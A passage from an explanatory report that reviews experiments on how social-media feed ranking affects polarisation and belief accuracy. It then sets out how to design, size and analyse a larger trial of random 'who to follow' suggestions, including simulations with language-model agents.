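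The experiment ran for ten days, and the feeds changed for the last seven. One group had flagged posts pushed far down their feeds, which cut exposure to those posts by 91 per cent compared with a control group. Another saw extra flagged posts that matched their own politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. Afterwards, the first group felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than its control group, and the second felt 2.48 degrees colder. The lower ends of both intervals are close to zero (0.15 and 0.17 degrees), so the true effects could be much smaller. But two effects in opposite directions, in separate samples, are more convincing than either would be alone. About three quarters of participants hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

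The extra posts were hostile and came mostly from a participant's own side of politics, so seeing more hostile posts from one's own side did make people more hostile in this study. By contrast, Nyhan and colleagues had removed like-minded posts of every kind, and uncivil content in their participants' feeds fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent.

The largest test of this approach is by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for algorithms that might improve public life, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension applied them to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people in the US between September 2024 and February 2025. Chance decided whether a participant got one of the five rankers or the platforms' own ranking:

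- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones that contradict the usual picture of a side, such as a Democratic politician opposing reparations for African-Americans.
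- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, matched to the topics a user already saw.

All five pointed towards lower affective polarisation, but the effects were small. In standard deviations, with an index that combines thermometer ratings and how comfortable people are with friends from each party:

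| Ranker | Affective polarisation | Quality of experience on the platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| All five together | −0.027 | −0.038 |

The pooled reduction of 0.027 is statistically significant, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.003 to 0.051. Among the individual rankers, only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" produced significant reductions. The estimates are too imprecise to conclude that only these two work. The best and worst results differ by 0.033, with a standard error of about 0.025, so the order of the rankers could easily change in another sample.

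People reported worse experiences with the two rankers that added news and surprising political posts from accounts they didn't follow. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that negative news is unpleasant, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, or that the new posts displaced ones they valued. Any of these could also apply to posts from randomly suggested people. Users didn't leave, though, and their daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X.

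The thermometer gap shrank by 1.48 degrees, from an average of about 40. Warmer feelings towards the other party and cooler feelings towards one's own contributed about equally, and neither change was significant by itself. Stray and colleagues describe the reduction as undoing two and a half years of growing polarisation, since the gap in the US has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year. The equivalent in years varies with the estimate of past growth. Levy reports that the same gap grew by between 3.83 and 10.52 degrees from 1996 to 2016, depending on which survey respondents are included, and at those rates 1.48 degrees would equal about three to nearly eight years of growth.

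The experiment changed people's feeds for six months, but the last survey of their attitudes was in January, after at most about four and a half months of exposure. Three of the rankers started a month later than the others. Only 3,739 people answered the January survey, though people with changed feeds were no more likely to drop out than the rest.

Stray and colleagues compare their result with Levy's and Piccardi's and think that a replicable pattern may be emerging. The direction does agree, but the figures measure different things:

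| Trial | Compared with | What the thermometer measured | Change in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, offered opposing outlets | People offered like-minded outlets | Gap between the two sides | −0.58 |
| Levy, subscribed because of the offer | People who subscribed to like-minded outlets | Gap between the two sides | −0.96 |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | Unchanged feed | Warmth towards the other side | +2.11 |
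| Stray and colleagues, all rankers | Unchanged feed | Gap between the two sides | −1.48 |

### Whether beliefs become more accurate

Few of these trials tested what people knew. Stray and colleagues gave participants five recent political headlines in each survey, some altered to be false, and asked which were true. None of the rankers had a significant effect. Add News, a ranker designed to inform people, produced the lowest estimate, 0.089 standard deviations below the control group, though the margin of error easily includes zero. Five headlines are a crude test, and people may have learned things from the news that the quiz didn't cover.

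Among participants who weren't Democrats, the rankers together lowered scores by a statistically significant 0.147 standard deviations, while the estimate for Democrats was slightly positive. With several subgroups and eight survey outcomes, a few such differences will turn up by chance. This result is a good reason to include a knowledge test in later trials, but it isn't a reason to think that the rankers misinformed Republicans.

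On Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues cut exposure to sources that repeatedly post misinformation from 0.76 to 0.55 per cent of views. The change made no detectable difference to whether people believed false claims that suited their party. It removed less than one post a day from these sources, so a large effect would have been surprising.

People can become more accurate without hearing from the other side. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, asked people factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to give different answers. After people saw the estimates of others from their own party, their answers became more accurate, and the two parties' answers moved closer together.

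Averaging partly explains how that can happen. Suppose Nadia and three friends who also support the closure estimate that 10, 20, 30 and 60 per cent of shoppers come by car, when the truth is 40. Their average error is 20 points. If each moves halfway towards the group's average of 30, their estimates become 20, 25, 30 and 45, and the average error falls to 12.5, although nobody has learned a new fact. The group's average is still too low, because averaging alone can't correct a shared bias. Even so, an echo chamber may do its members less harm if they exchange numerical estimates rather than slogans.

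### Why the results differ

The trials differ most obviously in how much political disagreement they added. Bail's bots retweeted 24 political messages from the other side every day. On Facebook, the average participant with the changed feed saw about 71 cross-cutting posts a day instead of 55. If about 7 per cent of the extra posts were political, as in the median user's feed, the experiment added roughly one political post a day from the other side. Television, friends and colleagues would easily outweigh that.

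Stray and colleagues' participants also had little exposure to the changed feeds. They spent about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser, and the extension didn't affect their phones. Piccardi's participants, whose feelings changed more in a week, spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary by the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team, makes the plausible but untested prediction that effects would be larger if a platform adopted the rankers, because they would also reach phones and because writers and politicians would start to adapt their posts.

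By this standard, random suggestions are a very weak treatment. In the earlier example, replacing three suggestions in ten connected a user with about four opponents over a year. If the feed ranker handled their posts as it handled the butcher's, the user would see about four political posts a month from them, compared with more than 700 from one of Bail's bots. Random suggestions could still widen someone's network, but a trial that looked for a change of opinion after a month would very probably find none.

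How long an effect lasts matters as much as how long people are exposed. Piccardi's participants reported less anger and sadness while reading the calmer feed, but not in the survey afterwards. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge summary, a single intervention, such as an advert or a conversation, narrows the thermometer gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but the effect wears off. A changed feed has a smaller effect, but the exposure continues.

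Dose can't explain everything, because the trials also added different kinds of content. Bail's bots amplified prominent partisans, Levy's outlets published ordinary news, and Stray's rankers looked for posts that both sides might accept. Opinions moved away from the partisans in Bail's trial, while feelings toward the other side improved slightly in the other two. The Challenge team also uses the kind of content to explain why its result differed from those of the Facebook experiments, which showed people more content from the other side without selecting the conciliatory part. This explanation is probably right, but nobody has yet compared partisan and conciliatory opponents in the same trial, so it rests on comparing different people, years and platforms.

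Whether a trial reports an effect can also depend on which outcome it measures. Levy found a change in feeling but not in opinion. In Gauthier's experiment on X, switching the algorithm on changed opinions but not affective polarisation. Bail and colleagues mainly measured policy opinion, so their result doesn't show whether Republicans came to dislike Democrats more. Null and positive results can also be close in size. Nyhan and colleagues describe estimates of up to 0.03 standard deviations as no measurable effect, while Stray and colleagues report 0.027 as a success. The two studies' results on affective polarisation probably do differ, since Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.02, but the difference is only between a very small effect and none.

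How fixed people's opinions are should matter too, though the evidence is thin. Liu and colleagues chose gun control because it divides Americans by party, and the minimum wage because it does so less. They found two effects on opinion, both on the minimum wage, but they found none in their other experiment on that topic. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that people's minds are especially hard to change during a presidential campaign. Opinions about a main street might be easier to change, because people like Nadia have no party line to defend and may not have thought about deliveries before.

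Most of the trials that changed real feeds for weeks used public figures or news outlets, or reordered existing posts. Bail and colleagues suspected that dislike of elites may have contributed to the backfire and asked for studies of contact with ordinary people. Such contact isn't automatically friendlier, since disagreement in Balietti's experiment made people feel less close even to someone with similar interests. But a neighbour who mostly posts about his hobbies gives people other reasons to like him, and none of the large trials tested the effect of meeting opponents that way.

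## How to run a larger trial of random suggestions

Most of the large trials on real platforms changed feeds, not suggestions of people. Proma and colleagues changed the suggestions, but only for an hour. To test whether random suggestions widen the range of views people encounter, a trial would have to change the suggestions on a working platform and follow users for months.

### Change only the suggestions

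The researchers should change only who appears in the suggestion box. The number of suggestions, their position and the feed ranker should be the same for everyone. The Rochester experiment also changed whose answers people read.

It is better to test several numbers of random suggestions than just one. If the suggestion box holds ten people, four groups could get 0, 1, 3 or 10 random ones. A platform might accept three but not ten. The group with ten is still useful because it would show the largest effect that random suggestions can have, and if even ten do nothing, there is little reason to study smaller numbers. The group with one would test whether a very small amount of randomness makes almost no difference, as in Dantas Franco and colleagues' simulations.

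A suggested friend of a friend usually comes with a line such as "followed by Sam", and a suggested stranger does not, so some of the difference in take-up will come from that line. Researchers could remove it for everyone, but keeping it is probably better because strangers would also lack it in a real launch.

### Assign clusters of users

When one user follows someone new, other users' feeds change too. Suppose Nadia gets random suggestions and her sister gets the usual ones. Nadia follows a butcher and reposts his argument about deliveries, so her sister reads it too. The platform may then suggest the butcher to her sister because Nadia follows him. A trial that assigns users individually would still count the sister as unaffected by random suggestions.

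Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, simulated how much such a test misses. In the model, people post more when their friends post more. The strength of this response, s, is 0 when friends have no influence, and posting grows without limit when s reaches 1. On networks where people have similar numbers of friends, a test that assigns individuals measures only a fraction of the effect of launching a feature to everyone, about 1 − s. If s is 0.5, the test misses about half. Running it longer doesn't help, because the difference between the two groups settles early while the effect of a full launch is still building up.

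Assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same dose recovers some of the missing effect:

share of the launch effect measured ≈ (1 − s) / (1 − sφ)

Here φ is the share of friendships that fall inside clusters. With s at 0.5, the test measures 67 per cent of the effect if half of friendships are inside clusters, and 91 per cent if nine tenths are. Clusters helped much less on networks with a few extremely popular accounts, and very large clusters made the estimates worse there. Real platforms have both close communities and popular accounts, but none of the five kinds of network in the simulations had both.

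Random suggestions also undo part of the benefit of assigning users by cluster. Trencséni simulated a feature that makes people add friends. When the new friends were friends of friends, they mostly belonged to the same cluster, and the test still measured most of the effect. When they were random users, about half were in the other group, and the measured share of the effect fell as fast as it did with individual assignment.

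One way around this is to draw each user's random suggestions only from clusters that get the same dose, so that a user at three in ten is randomly shown only other users at three in ten. The draw should cover all of those clusters, because the user's own cluster would consist mostly of friends of friends, who tend to agree. Neither of Trencséni's two versions restricts the pool like this, so this design needs its own simulation before anyone relies on it.

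Facebook has a working system for trials of this kind. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes how it assigns some users individually and others by cluster in the same experiment. If users at the same dose behave differently under the two designs, they must be affecting each other, and the size of the difference indicates by how much. LinkedIn has used smaller clusters, each built around one member. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that a later version of LinkedIn's method increased the sample size fivefold without lowering cluster quality.

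Facebook's clusters go out of date as people make new ties, and refreshing them means halting every experiment that uses them. A trial of random suggestions should therefore fix its clusters at the start and record how quickly ties between them grow. Facebook also logs which users reach the feature under test, so that analysts can leave out the rest. A trial of random suggestions could likewise count only people who opened a page with suggestions on it. This is safe only if the dose doesn't affect who opens the page, which the researchers can check by comparing how many people opened it in each group.

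### Record four outcomes for months

The researchers need a log of every suggestion each user saw, and of every follow and unfollow with its date. They also need a record of the posts each user saw, marked to show which came from suggested accounts, because the feed ranker may place those posts too low for users to see. Surveys before, during and after the trial would cover opinions on specific issues and feelings towards the other side.

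The trial should last at least six months. In the earlier example, making three in ten suggestions random added about four opponents to a user's follow list in a year, so a month would add only about a third of an opponent. The researchers should also keep collecting data after the suggestions return to normal, because Gauthier and colleagues found that people keep following accounts they discovered through an algorithm.

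### How many people

The Rochester groups revised 22.9 and 27.4 per cent of their ratings. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.229 × 0.771 + 0.274 × 0.726] / (0.274 − 0.229)² ≈ 1,450

independent answers. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent.

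If each person gives five answers, with an assumed correlation of 0.3 between them, the number of answers needed per group rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, to about 3,200. That is 640 people per group, about eight times as many as in the experiment.

People in the same cluster also resemble each other, which raises the number again, by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. Here m is the number of people in a cluster and r is the correlation between two members' average answers:

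| People per cluster | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,270 people in 13 clusters | 3,800 people in 38 clusters |
| 1,000 | 7,000 people in 7 clusters | 32,600 people in 33 clusters |

A trial with larger clusters needs many more people but hardly fewer clusters. Seven clusters per group is too few whatever their size, because one unusual cluster could decide the result. Using many small clusters requires fewer people, but it puts more friends in different clusters, so more of the effect leaks between groups.

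The 4.5-point difference is itself a shaky target, because users of a platform can ignore a suggested stranger. The number needed depends heavily on the outcome:

| Outcome | Assumed difference | People per group, before clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents followed in six months | 0.65 against 2.0 | 11 |
| Ratings revised | 22.9% against 27.4% | 640 |
| Ratings revised, half the difference | 22.9% against 25.2% | 2,500 |
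| Opinion on a scale | 0.03 standard deviations | 17,400 |

The first row uses the earlier example with three random suggestions in ten, and it assumes that users differ only by chance. Real users vary much more, but even five times the variation would require fewer than 60 people per group. A modest trial can therefore show whether people accept random suggestions, but detecting a change of opinion could take tens of thousands of people. Adjusting for each person's opinion before the trial would reduce the last figure to about 6,300 if the answers before and after correlate at 0.8.

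Comparing three doses with the control group also raises the number of people needed by about a third, if the 5 per cent significance level is divided by three as a standard precaution. More people are needed to allow for dropout. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge expected to recruit about 15,000 people and keep at most 80 per cent of them, but it recruited fewer, and only about 40 per cent of those answered its last survey of attitudes. At that rate, a trial that needs 640 people per group at the end has to start with 1,600 per group.

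### Fix the analysis in advance

Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data can usually find some difference between groups. Publishing the analysis plan first prevents this. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024) registered the plan for *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* one day before the trial was due to start. The plan lists the survey questions, the subgroups and a control group twice as large as any other, which is sensible when several groups are compared with the same control.

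It also lists ten primary outcomes. If none of the changes had any effect and the outcomes were unrelated, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one looked significant. A trial of random suggestions would do better with one primary outcome, such as the share of posts a user sees from people on the other side, and one main comparison, such as three random suggestions against none.

The plan should also specify how to label accounts and how to count neutral ones, since both choices can change the result. The analysis should compare the full groups, including users who ignored every suggestion, because users who accept suggested strangers probably differ from those who don't. The plan should also specify how the analysis will allow for clusters.

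### Routes to a trial in late 2026

| Route | Can it change whom the platform suggests? | Can it assign whole clusters? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with a platform | Yes | Yes |
| Browser extension | Probably, on computers | Not in practice |
| Custom feed on an open network | No, only which posts appear | Only by recruiting groups of friends |
| Data access under the Digital Services Act | No | No |

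Only cooperation with a platform allows the full design, and LinkedIn has already done something close to it. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (2022) analysed experiments on the site's "People You May Know" suggestions that covered more than 20 million people over five years. As Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job* explains, LinkedIn's engineers, while adjusting the algorithm, randomly varied how many suggestions people got and how many of those were weak ties, meaning people with few shared contacts. The researchers studied whether people changed jobs, but a similar experiment could measure the range of views people see.

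UPI (2022) reported that LinkedIn did not notify the users it experimented on. A trial that surveys people about politics needs their consent, which is harder to get when whole clusters receive the same treatment, because most members will never answer a survey. A platform could announce the experiment publicly, let people opt out, and survey only volunteers. The platform can still refuse the trial, stop it, or restrict what the researchers publish.

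A browser extension doesn't need the platform's permission. It should be able to change a suggestion box much as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed feeds, though only on computers. Its users are scattered volunteers who mostly don't know each other, so it can't also change the suggestions their friends see. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge assigned people individually.

Bluesky, an open social network, lets anyone build a feed that other users can choose. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) used this for an eight-week randomised trial. Participants set their assigned feed as the default, logged in twice a day and answered a survey every week. Many sign-ups were fake, so the researchers removed duplicate internet addresses and required signs of real activity on each account. Bluesky's posts and follows are public, so researchers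 can record whom people follow without asking the company for data.

Building such feeds is also getting easier. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduced MySky in September 2026, an adjustable feed open to anyone with a Bluesky account. But a custom feed selects posts, so it could show a random stranger's posts without putting the stranger in the suggestion box. This would be a useful test of whether people follow strangers whose posts they have read, but it would not test "Who to follow".

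Researchers could use the Digital Services Act to get platform data on which suggestions people receive and which they accept, but not to change those suggestions. Enforcement of the data-access rules has been slow, according to Pisani and colleagues. The Act also requires very large platforms to offer a recommender option that doesn't rely on profiling. If a platform met this rule by suggesting people at random, researchers could study the users who chose that option, though they would be a self-selected group.

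### Rehearsing with language-model agents

Researchers can rehearse a trial at low cost in a simulation whose users are agents driven by language models. They may find that the logs lack a necessary detail, that two doses are too close together, or that the planned analysis misses an effect they built into the simulation.

Its results are a poor forecast, though. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, rebuilt an earlier echo-chamber simulation and changed whose opinions the agents saw. They measured polarisation as the variance of the agents' beliefs, and used the correlation between each agent's belief and its neighbours' beliefs as an echo-chamber index:

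| Agents saw | Polarisation | Echo-chamber index |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours with similar beliefs | 2.722 | 0.382 |
| Random neighbours | 2.431 | 0.447 |
| Neighbours with opposing beliefs | 1.796 | 0.412 |

Random exposure lowered polarisation but did not lower the index, so the population's beliefs moved closer together while neighbours stayed about as alike as before. The small rise in the index is probably noise, because these are averages of five runs and the index varied by about 0.11 between runs in a related version. Random exposure here meant choosing at random among an agent's existing neighbours, which is a much weaker change than suggesting strangers.

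The index also depended on how the researchers built the agents. In a version where agents could post and reply, it was 0.41. It fell to 0.19 with simpler memory, and to −0.11 when a different small model, Qwen3.5-4B, replaced GPT-4o-mini. In another of their studies, agents that saw ten posts took about 16 actions in response, far more than people would.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found an even larger effect from a trivial change. Their agents played ten rounds of a game in which each player either cooperates or betrays the other. Reformatting the description of a player's character from a paragraph into a bullet list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2 but only about 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2. In their echo-chamber simulation, showing agents ten posts instead of five made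 interaction more one-sided, while changing the length of the agents' memory made no significant difference.

Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims should survive more such changes, and that claims about policy should survive the most. By that standard, a simulation could help to choose doses for a trial, but a platform shouldn't adopt random suggestions just because simulated agents responded well to them. The main unknown is whether people follow strangers who disagree with them, and keep following them. A simulated agent's response comes from its training and instructions, so more agents or more runs would not settle this.

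### What people post, and effects at full scale

Changing what people see can also change what they write. Clementson (2026) argues in a commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available for everyone to read. A trial that finds no change in readers' beliefs could still miss this effect.

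Some experimental evidence supports the idea. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 people in a simulated social network. Ranking by engagement filled feeds with moral and emotional posts that favoured the reader's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal such posts were, which made them intend to post more like them. The studies measured intentions in an artificial setting, so the effect on real posting could be smaller.

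Random suggestions could also affect what people write. If people who want the main street closed start following the butcher, he might explain his deliveries more carefully, or he might stop mentioning the street. Either change would be hard to detect in a trial that assigns individuals, because most of his followers would still be people he met in the usual way. If the trial assigns clusters, more of his followers will get the same dose of random suggestions as he does. The researchers should collect what participants post as well as what they see.

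No trial of a few clusters can fully reproduce a launch to everyone. One way to estimate the effect of a full launch is to test the feature across the whole platform at two levels of coverage, one after the other. In Trencséni's main model, average posting rises in a straight line with the share of users who get a feature, so two points give the slope. This approach could also work for exposure. Suppose the average user sees 10 posts a week from the other side when 10 per cent of users get random suggestions, and 12 when 50 per cent do. The slope is 2 / 0.4, so a full launch would add about 5 posts a week. But if an election adds one more post between the two measurements, the estimate rises to 7.5, so the method needs two periods close together without major events.

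Pisani and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, instead uses a model fitted to real behaviour. One part estimates how many posts by each prominent account a user sees, and the other estimates whether the user retweets them. They fitted six settings for each month of Italian Twitter data. To simulate a new feed, they changed the settings for a random 10 to 100 per cent of users and repeated the simulation 10,000 times for each month of data. When only a tenth of users had a chronological feed, segregation still fell in 86 per cent of simulations.

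The method can't yet handle random suggestions. Users in the model can't retweet an account they didn't retweet the month before, so they never find anyone new. The model also includes only politicians and news outlets as sources, not ordinary people. Researchers could add a step in which users follow strangers, with acceptance and unfollowing rates taken from a trial. They would also need to stop picking users at random in the simulations, because the people who turn on an optional setting for random suggestions would probably be those who already like hearing from strangers.
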